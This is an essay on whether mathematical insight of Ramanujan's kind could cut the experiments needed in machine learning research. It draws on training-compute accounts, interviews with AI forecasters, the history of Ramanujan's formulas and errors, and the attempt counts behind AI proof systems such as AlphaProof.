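# Whether Ramanujan-style mathematical insight transfers to empirical machine learning research

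## The claim that insight can replace trial and error

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who filled notebooks with thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs. Other mathematicians later proved most of them, and people now use his name to describe someone who can see answers that others would have to search for.

Some people carry his example over to machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems by fitting them to data instead of writing out rules. Researchers in that field make most of their progress by experiment, and experiments use a great deal of computing power. A sufficiently brilliant researcher, human or artificial, could supposedly do without most of them. Written out, the argument runs like this:

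1. Exceptional minds reach correct results with far fewer trials than other people need.
2. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to exceed those minds.
3. Exceptional thought saves trials in machine learning as it does in mathematics.
4. So AI systems may be able to do machine learning research with few experiments.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which people seldom state. Mathematics has a strong deductive structure, meaning that its results follow from known premises by reasoning alone. It is an open question how much of machine learning has that structure. The two fields also differ in what it takes to find out whether an attempt has worked.

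"Insight" here means reaching a good candidate answer or a correct conclusion without the trials normally needed to find it. A trial is one attempt at an answer, and a check is whatever determines whether the attempt succeeded.

### What a training run is

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. A training run fits these values to data. It starts with more or less random parameters. It then measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. For a language model, the examples are text, and the error (the "loss") reflects how badly the network predicts the next word or piece of a word. Before the run starts, the researcher has to choose the network's shape, the mix of data, the size of the parameter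 shifts and much else.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how a team makes those choices. Before training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, the company, which hosts and builds openly available models, tested its options with ablations, short training runs that each change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The standard ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers then compared the model's loss, and its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, with those of the unchanged version. They needed both measures because loss alone can mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but it may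 be no more capable.

Hugging Face's playbook argues that "reasoning alone isn't enough" to replace experiments. For example, training a model on arXiv's enormous collection of scientific papers doesn't in practice make it better at science and mathematics, and can even make small models worse. The playbook attributes this to the papers being too specialised and too narrow in style. That explanation is plausible, but so was the expectation that the papers would help, and it took a measurement to choose between them. The effects of changes to a training set-up also don't simply add up, so a researcher who knows what two changes do separately may still not know what they do together.

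The team ran more than 100 ablations. Together with one restart and the debugging around it, these used 161,280 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip used for one hour), compared with 276,480 for the main run. The figures come from one competent team working to a deadline of about three months, so they don't show the minimum a better team would need. They also leave out experiments that other people had already run. Hugging Face advises starting from a proven design because thousands of earlier runs have refined it, and a researcher who takes that advice skips many trials without any special insight.

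Larger companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The remainder includes trial and error, but also generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Even so, insight could save a lot of computing if it can replace trial and error.

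### What the two sides hold

Tom Davidson sets out the sceptic's case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic argues that "ML is empirical", so people have to run experiments to know what works. "You can't do it a priori", the sceptic says, meaning by reasoning ahead of any observation. The sceptic grants that researchers could use their computing power better, but only up to a point, after which more thinkers don't help. The sceptic adds that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each advance takes more experiments than the one before.

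Davidson raises this objection to answer it. He thinks abundant thought would let researchers run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop unpromising ones early and start with better ideas. Any discovery that makes training more efficient also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. He adds a limiting case, which he tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which unlimited artificial researchers simulate an experiment by doing the network's arithmetic in their heads. He calls this a toy example and says it won't be feasible. It is also weaker support than it seems for replacing experiments with thought, because researchers who perform every multiplication in a training run have carried out that run, only less efficiently than a computer would.

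Most of the AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* agreed with the sceptic about what slows them down, naming the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and the blogger Scott Alexander did not claim that experiments would become unnecessary when they spoke with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. They had just published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent soon afterwards. Kokotajlo described research taste as the ability to learn from data and to get more from the available compute by "running the right experiments instead of flailing around". He said that once AI has automated the research, the remaining limits are taste and compute. For physical technologies, he said explicitly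 that the scenario does not have superintelligent systems skip the experiments and jump to the right answers. He claimed that a better mind "needs less doing to achieve the same amount of learning".

Kokotajlo cited the AI industry as evidence, where small companies with a clear vision have repeatedly beaten large ones that had more computing power and ran more experiments. This is a fair reason to doubt that compute decides everything, but it doesn't isolate the effect of insight, since a small company may also be better organised. Alexander suggested that engineers who now do half their work by simulation and half by physical testing might give way to AIs that do 90% by simulation. That could matter a lot for rockets, but it applies poorly to machine learning, where the thing being tested is already a computation and a faithful simulation of a training run takes as much compute as the run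 itself.

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who worked at the research group Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, took the opposing view in another 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. Besiroglu argued that experiments and thought are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. He noted that new algorithms come mostly from laboratories with a lot of computing hardware and rarely from universities. He was also sceptical of researchers' accounts of their own ideas. He said they credit advances to some elegant piece of physics, but that this is often an ad hoc story that makes the work more compelling to reviewers.

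Patel objected, citing a survey Kokotajlo had described to him. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how they would fare with one thirtieth of their compute, and they guessed that they would still make about a third of their usual progress. If they were right, thought would be replacing a good deal of experiment. Erdil answered that a single researcher with little compute still benefits from what better-supplied colleagues discover. Nobody has run an entire industry on a thirtieth of its compute, he argued, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. He seems right about that, and the survey answers were only guesses. But such an experiment might equally show that industries can adapt.

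All four men accept that research needs both thought and experiments. They disagree about how many experiments good thinking can replace, and how long it can keep doing so.

### Counting the cost of a discovery

A simple piece of accounting makes that disagreement easier to handle:

cost of discovery = (number of trials × cost of one check) + cost of thinking

In mathematics, a trial might be an attempted proof, which a computer program can check step by step if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. In machine learning, researchers usually check an idea by training a model and scoring it on a test. Making the attempt and checking it are then nearly the same step, and each new attempt requires another training run.

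The following figures are illustrative, and they leave out the cost of thinking.

| Number of trials | Each check costs $0.001 | Each check costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $0.001 | $100 |

Suppose insight cuts a search from 1,000 trials to 100. This saves 90 cents if each trial costs a tenth of a cent, and $90,000 if each costs $100, though the more expensive search still costs $10,000. Even a researcher whose first guess is right must pay $100 to confirm it, a hundred times the cost of the whole unguided search at the lower price. Closing that gap requires a cheaper check or a reason to trust the answer without one.

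A hundred dollars is also a reasonable price for a check. Denain and Wu assumed that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At those prices, Hugging Face's standard ablation, which takes about 288 GPU hours, costs roughly $430 to $860.

The formula is a simplification, partly because the resources needed for a check aren't fixed. Researchers can test an idea on a small network and hope the answer holds for a large one. They can also train on less data. Hugging Face ran some of its SmolLM3 tests on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the eventual 11 trillion. In its experience, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be ruled out, but a change that helps needs longer testing before anyone relies on it. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that conclusions from small runs about which data is better can flip after minor adjustments to the training settings.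 Results also vary with the random numbers used to start a run, so one check may need several repeats.

Two projects can spend the same amount on experiments and learn quite different things, because the order of the experiments also matters. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a researcher with one chip and plenty of time can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a researcher with many chips and little time has to choose most experiments without seeing the results of the others.

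### Proposing, predicting and deriving

Insight can reduce trial and error by proposing better candidates, by predicting how an experiment will turn out, or by deriving the result. People arguing about insight tend to switch between these, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A researcher who proposes better candidates needs fewer trials but still has to check each one. This fits Alexander's description of discovery, which he told Patel seems to come from having good heuristics (rules of thumb) and applying them until one gets lucky. Learning more from each result also reduces the number of trials, because it improves the next proposal. One can measure the saving by giving two researchers the same problem and equipment and comparing how much computing each uses to reach the same score.

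Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test measures the last two skills, which they call experimental taste, on problems that someone else has chosen. The person or AI model under test only describes experiments. A separate AI system, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Experiments run on a single H100, with a limit of 40 GPU hours. If a human expert needs 20 GPU hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The design doesn't count the resources used for thinking, since the model may generate as much text as it likes within the time limit. The tasks are also designed to give quick feedback, so the results may not carry over to research where a single check takes months.

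Predicting a result saves more, because the researcher can discard a bad idea without running it. How much more depends on the forecast's accuracy, and the arXiv example shows how a reasonable forecast can fail. Good evidence would be a record of predictions, made before anyone knew the outcome, that beat a simple rule such as always guessing that a new method won't help. Skill at judging finished papers is weaker evidence, because the judge can read the results instead of predicting them.

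Deriving a result means reasoning to it from premises one already has grounds to accept. In the ideal case, this requires no training run, only thought and perhaps a quick check of the proof. But the premises have to be true of real networks and real data, and the conclusion has to concern something the researcher wants to know, such as which of two designs will score higher. A convincing example would be a derivation written down before the measurement that used no constants from earlier runs. Derivations that appear after the experiment count for much less because, as Besiroglu argued, people who already know the answer can nearly always find an elegant route to it.

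Most of Ramanujan's formulas first reached readers without proofs, so other people still had to check them, regardless of how he had found them.

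## How Ramanujan and other mathematicians used calculation

According to people who worked with Ramanujan or studied his papers, he calculated a great deal and saw more in the results than almost anyone else could. His own account, taken literally, would mean that he needed no trials. He credited his formulas to his family's goddess and described visions in which scrolls of mathematics unfolded before his eyes.

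### The letter to Hardy

In January 1913, Ramanujan was a clerk at the port office in Madras, earning £20 a year. He wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy and enclosed pages of results without proofs. Stephen Wolfram, who founded the company behind the mathematical software Mathematica, counts over 120 of them (*Who Was Ramanujan?*). Bruce Berndt, a number theorist who has spent decades proving and editing Ramanujan's formulas, counts 67 in the pages that survive and says that at least two pages are missing (*How much of Ramanujan's work has been lost?*).

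Hardy replied that he needed to see proofs. Ramanujan answered that if he explained his methods, Hardy would send him to the lunatic asylum, since under his theory the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … came to −1/12. (Mathematicians now have an accepted way of assigning that value to the sum.) Ramanujan instead asked Hardy to verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". Wolfram notes that Ramanujan was most pleased about the results Hardy already knew, because they showed that his approach worked, and infers that Ramanujan hadn't been sure of his results himself.

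Some of Ramanujan's results were wrong, including the ones he cared about most. He told Hardy that he had an expression for the number of primes below any given number, with negligible error. Hardy's obituary of him, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, calls the work on primes his "one great failure". Ramanujan had found the main terms of the classical formulas, but by invalid methods, and none of his approximations was as close as he thought.

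The cause was that Ramanujan didn't know about the complex zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the infinitely many complex numbers at which it equals zero. Primes thin out smoothly on average, but their actual count fluctuates around that average in a way that depends on these zeros. He had in effect worked out how primes would behave if the zeros didn't exist.

He made a similar mistake about numbers that are squares or sums of two squares, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10. His main term for how many there are up to a given size was correct. The German mathematician Edmund Landau had published it in 1908, and Ramanujan had found it without seeing a French or German book. But he claimed that his own version, an integral, left only a very small error. Hardy says it was no more accurate than Landau's simpler formula.

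In both cases Ramanujan had the main term right but misjudged the remainder. That kind of mistake is hard to spot in small tables, because the main term accounts for nearly all of each value. Nobody knows how far he had tested these formulas, so we can't say whether he was misled by his calculations or simply trusted his theory.

### What the slate left out

Ramanujan did most of his work in India on a slate because paper was expensive. According to Ken Ono, a mathematician interviewed in *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* (Schneider, 2012), Ramanujan copied results worth keeping onto paper, then wiped the slate and started again.

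Berndt told Schneider that Ramanujan's earlier notebooks contain more than 3,200 results, of which no more than half a dozen are wrong. But these are the formulas Ramanujan chose to copy out, and the notebooks could look the same whether he guessed right every time or threw away nine guesses out of ten. Berndt also says that the "lost" notebook, from the last year of Ramanujan's life, has more errors, which he attributes to speculation and to formulas Ramanujan had no time to finish before he died. That notebook may be closer to what Ramanujan wrote on his slate.

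Hardy says Ramanujan worked "by induction from numerical examples" far more than most modern mathematicians did; that is, he computed particular cases and generalised from them. Ramanujan had an exceptional memory for numbers, but he multiplied large ones in the ordinary way. When he and Percy MacMahon, a British artillery major and expert calculator, independently computed the same table, MacMahon was generally slightly faster and more accurate.

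Wolfram adds that Ramanujan often used numerical approximations in arguments that led to exact results. In a paper of 1914, he noticed that a complicated expression came out very close to a whole number. Most mathematicians would have thought this an amusing coincidence, Wolfram says, but Ramanujan looked for others like it and built a theory around them. The theory gave him new ways to compute π. One of the approximations in that paper is

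1/(2π√2) ≈ 1103/99²

which makes π about 3.14159273, correct to six decimal places. The full series took far fewer terms than earlier methods to reach a given accuracy.

Wolfram concludes that Ramanujan was "in some fundamental sense an experimental mathematician". Hardy, who cared a great deal about proof, gives much the same description. His agreement matters because Wolfram has spent much of his own career on computer experiments and might be expected to see Ramanujan as similar to himself.

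Beyond that, historians are largely guessing. Wolfram qualifies his account of how Ramanujan decided which results were true with "presumably". Hardy, who knew Ramanujan for years, could say only that his results came from a mixture of argument, intuition and induction that Ramanujan couldn't explain coherently. They regularly discussed mathematics in Cambridge, but Berndt says no record of those conversations exists.

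In *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*, an interview with Rao, Berndt described a list of 40 of Ramanujan's related identities, all of which mathematicians had proved by 2001. In many cases the only known proofs used modular forms, and Ramanujan evidently didn't have the relevant ideas from that theory. So he reached those identities some other way, perhaps by a lost argument, a long calculation or an inspired guess.

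### A pattern in a table

The best-documented case of Ramanujan finding a pattern in numbers concerns partitions. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Mathematicians write this as p(4) = 5.

Listing partitions soon becomes hopeless, because p(200) is nearly four trillion. MacMahon computed every value up to 200 with a shortcut due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, which builds each value from earlier ones. To get p(n), one adds the values 1 and 2 places back in the table, subtracts those 5 and 7 places back, adds those 12 and 15 places back, and so on until one reaches the start of the table. For example, p(9) = p(8) + p(7) − p(4) − p(2) = 22 + 15 − 5 − 2 = 30. Ahlgren and Ono (2001), in *Addition and Counting*, set out the values in rows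 of five, roughly as Ramanujan would have seen them:

| k | p(5k) | p(5k+1) | p(5k+2) | p(5k+3) | p(5k+4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| 2 | 42 | 56 | 77 | 101 | 135 |
| 3 | 176 | 231 | 297 | 385 | 490 |

Every number in the last column is a multiple of 5. The definition of a partition gives no obvious reason for this. Ramanujan saw that the pattern continued and found two similar ones: p(7k+5) is always a multiple of 7, and p(11k+6) is always a multiple of 11.

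MacMahon's table covers 40 cases of the first pattern. That is good evidence, but it says nothing certain about the 41st. Ramanujan went on to prove all three patterns, and one of his formulas shows very directly why the first holds:

p(4) + p(9)x + p(14)x² + p(19)x³ + … = 5 × [(1−x⁵)(1−x¹⁰)(1−x¹⁵)…]⁵ / [(1−x)(1−x²)(1−x³)…]⁶

The fraction on the right expands to 1 + 6x + 27x² + 98x³ + …, and all its coefficients are whole numbers. Multiplying them by 5 gives 5, 30, 135, 490, …, so every number in the column must be a multiple of 5, however far the table extends. Hardy and MacMahon both chose this formula as the finest in all Ramanujan's work.

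### A formula tested against MacMahon's arithmetic

Hardy and Ramanujan also wanted a formula for the approximate size of p(n). They found this one:

p(n) ≈ exp(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3)

At n = 200, the exponent is about 36.276 and the denominator about 1,385.6, which gives roughly 4.100 trillion. The true value is 3.973 trillion, so the formula is about 3.2% too high. Hardy and Ramanujan, in *Asymptotic Formulae in Combinatory Analysis*, compared the formula with values MacMahon supplied. The formula was 14.5% too high at n = 10 and 5.1% too high at n = 80. The percentage error shrinks as n grows, but the absolute error grows, reaching about 127 billion at n = 200.

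To do better, they used a function whose coefficients are the partition numbers. This let them recover each p(n) as an integral around a path just inside the circle of radius 1. The function behaves very badly on that circle, and worst at x = 1. They got a much better formula by replacing the function near that point with a simpler one that behaves almost the same way there.

They were surprised by how accurate it was. For n = 61, 62 and 63, it missed by about +34, −35 and +37, on numbers of more than a million. The errors alternated in sign because the contribution from the next-worst point on the circle, x = −1, changes sign from one n to the next. Further points gave generally smaller corrections.

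They then tested the corrected formula on larger numbers. At n = 100, six terms came within 0.004 of MacMahon's value. For n = 200, they did their calculation before MacMahon had finished his, which makes this a real prediction:

| Terms included | Estimate of p(200) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,972,998,993,185.896 |
| 2 | 3,972,999,029,468.874 |
| 3 | 3,972,999,029,381.319 |
| 5 | 3,972,999,029,387.890 |
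| 8 | 3,972,999,029,388.004 |

MacMahon's answer was 3,972,999,029,388.

Hardy and Ramanujan had hoped for a good approximation, and these figures suggested that they could find an exact formula. They thanked MacMahon for his "very tedious calculations" and said that without the encouraging results, they would never have tried to prove anything so precise. They eventually proved that for every sufficiently large n, p(n) is the nearest whole number to a sum of this kind, provided the number of terms grows in proportion to √n.

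Hardy and Ramanujan needed the proof to know that their formula works for larger numbers such as 10,000, and how many terms it needs there, because agreement at 100 and 200 doesn't show either. The first eight terms of their series approximate p(n) well, so the numerical checks also didn't reveal that the infinite series diverges. About two decades later, Hans Rademacher found a slightly different series that does converge to p(n).

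### Other mathematicians' experiments

Ramanujan relied on examples more than most of his colleagues did, but mathematicians before and after him also worked this way. As a teenager in the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and noticed that near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that means about one in 14. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the resulting law in 1896.

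In 1944, Freeman Dyson, then a student and later a physicist, tried to explain why p(5k+4) is always a multiple of 5. He subtracted the number of parts in each partition from its largest part, and called the result the rank. For the partitions of 4, the ranks are 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, which leave five different remainders when divided by 5. Ahlgren and Ono say he computed many more examples, and in every one, grouping the partitions by remainder gave five groups of equal size. He conjectured that this would always happen, and Oliver Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved it ten years later.

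Atkin later used computers to look for new patterns in the partition numbers. He remarked that finding new results about partitions is often harder than proving them, and recommended an "informed search on the machine". His own searches drew on a detailed theory of the functions involved, so he wasn't trying patterns at random.

Swinnerton-Dyer and Bryan Birch used an early Cambridge computer in a similar way around 1960. They were studying elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and wanted to know how many solutions in fractions each one has. This is very hard to determine directly, but it is easy to count solutions modulo a prime, where two numbers are treated as equal if they leave the same remainder after division by that prime. They did this for many primes and many curves, and found that curves with a larger supply of fractional solutions tended to have more solutions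 modulo primes. The conjecture they drew from this is now one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians have proved only special cases.

Software now does some of this searching. The Ramanujan Machine, which a group of Israeli researchers described in 2021, computes large numbers of continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions) and looks for matches with constants such as π or e to many decimal places. It doesn't prove the matches, but people have since proved some of them. In 2022, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged data over thousands of elliptic curves and saw waves that no one had predicted, which they called murmurations after the shapes that flocks of starlings make. Nina Zubrilina later proved that a closely related pattern exists for modular forms.

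In all these examples, mathematicians found the candidate result by calculating. The calculations were also easy enough that they could examine hundreds or thousands of cases before attempting a proof.

### Patterns that failed

Ramanujan's study of partition patterns also led him to a false conjecture. He noticed that p(99) is a multiple of 125 = 5³ and that p(116) is a multiple of 121 = 11². From examples like these, he guessed a rule covering every power of 5, 7 and 11. MacMahon's table stopped at n = 200, so it contained only one case for 125 and one for 121. The next cases are at n = 224 and n = 237.

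The rule implies that p(243) is a multiple of 7³, or 343, but Sarvadaman Chowla and Hansraj Gupta found in the 1930s that it isn't. Ahlgren and Ono are generous about the mistake, which is reasonable because the rule is right for powers of 5 and 11, and a weaker version holds for powers of 7. Ramanujan had found very nearly the whole truth from almost no evidence. But he could have avoided the mistake by extending the table by 43 entries.

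His 1913 letter contains another near miss. It concerns the coefficients of

1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …)

Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of xⁿ is the nearest whole number to

(1/4n) × [cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)]

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from exponentials. One can check this by hand, and it works for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20, the expression comes to about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true coefficient is 7,336. Hardy called the claim "quite untrue" but extremely interesting. It has the same form as the theorem about partitions that the two men later proved, in which the exact answer is the nearest whole number to an explicit formula. What it lacks is the further correction terms.

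Twenty cases would have been enough to refute that claim, but other false patterns survive far more testing. Adding up Gauss's density of primes gives the logarithmic integral, li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x. It exceeds the actual count by about 130 at a million, where there are 78,498 primes, and by about 1,700 at a billion. It is also too high at every other large value of x that anyone has checked. Yet in 1914, Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood proved that the actual count overtakes the estimate infinitely often. Later work suggests that this first happens near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large for anyone to count the primes below it directly.

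The Mertens conjecture failed in the same way. In it, each whole number scores 0 if it is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise, it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture, from the end of the nineteenth century, was that for every n greater than 1, the total score of the numbers from 1 to n lies between −√n and √n. It holds for every n that anyone has checked, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false in 1985, without finding a specific n at which it fails.

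Both patterns depend on the zeros of the zeta function, which also caused Ramanujan's errors about primes. Each zero contributes a wave, and the waves usually largely cancel one another. Very occasionally, enough of them line up to break the pattern, and this may first happen beyond the range of any table. Understanding the zeros therefore gave mathematicians a reason to distrust the evidence that a larger table of primes would not have given them. Even so, Odlyzko and te Riele needed a computer to calculate many of the zeros very precisely.

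Mathematicians can also use theory to find patterns that nobody would notice in a table. Ahlgren and Ono describe how Ono proved that every prime from 5 upwards has infinitely many partition patterns like Ramanujan's. One of the simplest for the prime 13 starts at n = 111,247 and applies to every 157,525,693rd partition number from there.

### How much of it was intuition

The obvious objection is that many people could calculate, but only Ramanujan found these things. MacMahon is the best example. He computed the partition table and was the better calculator, but Ramanujan noticed the multiples of 5 in it. Both men had the same data, so the difference between them can't have come from more trials. MacMahon may not have been looking for such patterns, so the comparison is imperfect, but it's about the closest historical one we have.

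Sometimes Ramanujan seems to have needed no trials. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on an online forum, repeats a well-known story about a puzzle. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the house numbers before house x have the same sum as those after it. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the puzzle, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

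One can reconstruct a route to the answer. The condition on the house numbers simplifies to x² = n(n+1)/2, which is the same as

(2n+1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

So (2n+1)/(2x) must be a fraction extremely close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 produces the best such fractions in order, and every second one satisfies the equation exactly: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408. The last of these gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range. Someone who knows this theory can go straight to the solution. Hardy thought Ramanujan's command of continued fractions, at least on the formal side, was beyond that of any other mathematician in the world.

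A recollection by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, published by the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (IMSc) in Chennai, is similar. Arthur Berry, who taught at Cambridge, was working out formulas on a blackboard when he saw that Ramanujan looked excited. Berry invited him to speak, and Ramanujan wrote down results that Berry hadn't yet proved. According to the recollection, he must have reached them "by pure intuition". But the class was on elliptic integrals, which were close to work Ramanujan had been doing for years, so he may have known the results already. Mahalanobis also recalled that Ramanujan made numerical conjectures, as other pure mathematicians do.

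The forum post asks whether explicit reasoning could ever reproduce this kind of intuition. It considers HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can pass smaller questions to further copies, so that all the reasoning takes place in explicit steps. The post accepts that such steps can verify Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done for most of them, but is less sure that they could produce the intuitions behind the results. It raises the same doubt about the intuitions of an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. One reply suggests that HCH would have to work out how the prover functions and then copy its reasoning, which might take vastly more effort than running the prover.

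The post draws a good distinction between finding and verifying, but it relies heavily on the idea that Ramanujan's way of thinking was unique. Hardy, who knew him, didn't believe that. He suspected that "all mathematicians think, at bottom, in the same kind of way", though he admitted he couldn't be confident. The argument also doesn't show that the intuition came without calculation, because explicit reasoning might be unable to reproduce a skill built up through years of working through examples.

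Ramanujan seems to have built his skill that way. As a schoolboy, he borrowed a book that listed thousands of theorems and enjoyed verifying its formulas. By the time he wrote to Hardy, he had been filling notebooks for years. Wolfram describes something similar, on a smaller scale, in his own work. After generating many complicated results by computer, he found he could often tell what the answer to a new integral would look like, without knowing any theorem that explained it. He then had the computer fill in the details and check whether he was right.

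## What AI results in mathematics cost in attempts

A company that builds an AI system for mathematics can, in principle, count every attempt the system makes, whereas nobody can count the trials Ramanujan made on his slate. The published figures are incomplete, but they still provide a good deal of information about how many attempts a result took, whether those attempts happened during training or on the problem itself, and what separated the right ones from the wrong ones.

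### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that other experts can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. In Lean, the user states the theorem and then gives commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of things still to prove. For example, if the goal is "A and B", one tactic splits it into two goals, A and B. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole argument and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. This check doesn't depend on who or what suggested the tactics, so a system can guess wildly and lose only the time Lean takes to reject each bad guess.

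*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits this kind of checking with "completely eliminating" hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. This is true of the steps of a proof, but the kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended. Someone who misstates a problem in Lean may get a correct proof of a different statement.

Formal proofs can also take a great deal of work. In 2026, an OpenAI model settled a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the formal version, in Lean, ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

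### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, is unusually well documented. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how it works:

1. **Turning problems into formal statements.** People had written far too few problems in Lean to train on, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because a statement that misrepresents the original problem is still something to prove or disprove.
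2. **Proposing steps.** A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. It had already trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. A search program tries its suggestions and spends most of its effort on the promising branches, much as a chess program does.
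3. **Checking.** Lean runs each tactic and rejects those that fail. The system tries to prove some statements and disprove others, choosing at random.
4. **Learning from successes.** Verified proofs and disproofs become training data, which makes the network more likely to suggest tactics that have worked. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward. Each tactic costs a point, so shorter proofs score better.
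5. **Training on variants.** For a very hard problem, the system generates related ones, such as simpler or more general versions. It then repeats steps 2 to 4 on these alone before returning to the original.

The main training, excluding work on variants, took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for 20 days.

The network needed much less search as training went on. Its final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more steps. The network had attempted millions of other problems by then, though anyone who saw only the final version at work might well call its performance insight.

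More attempts at the problem itself still helped. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates:

| Average chip time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
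| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first and solves less than twice as many of the IMO problems.

### From days to hours at the olympiad

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 olympiad soon after the organisers released the problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro produced hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

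It then proved three of the five, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, while contestants had nine hours for all six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. *International Business Times* calls this gold-medal-level performance (*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours. Human graders checked the results.

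DeepMind said its model explored several lines of thought in parallel, but neither company's announcement included the number of attempts or the amount of computing. A time limit doesn't determine either figure, because a thousand copies running at once for four and a half hours do about six months of work.

Systems that use Lean also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad by combining proof search with reasoning in ordinary language. Two other systems each solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam.

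### Searching with a score

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects and procedures. A language model edits a program, and an automatic test runs it and scores the result. The best programs go back to the model for further edits, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that this was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The procedure was hard to find, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the algebra.

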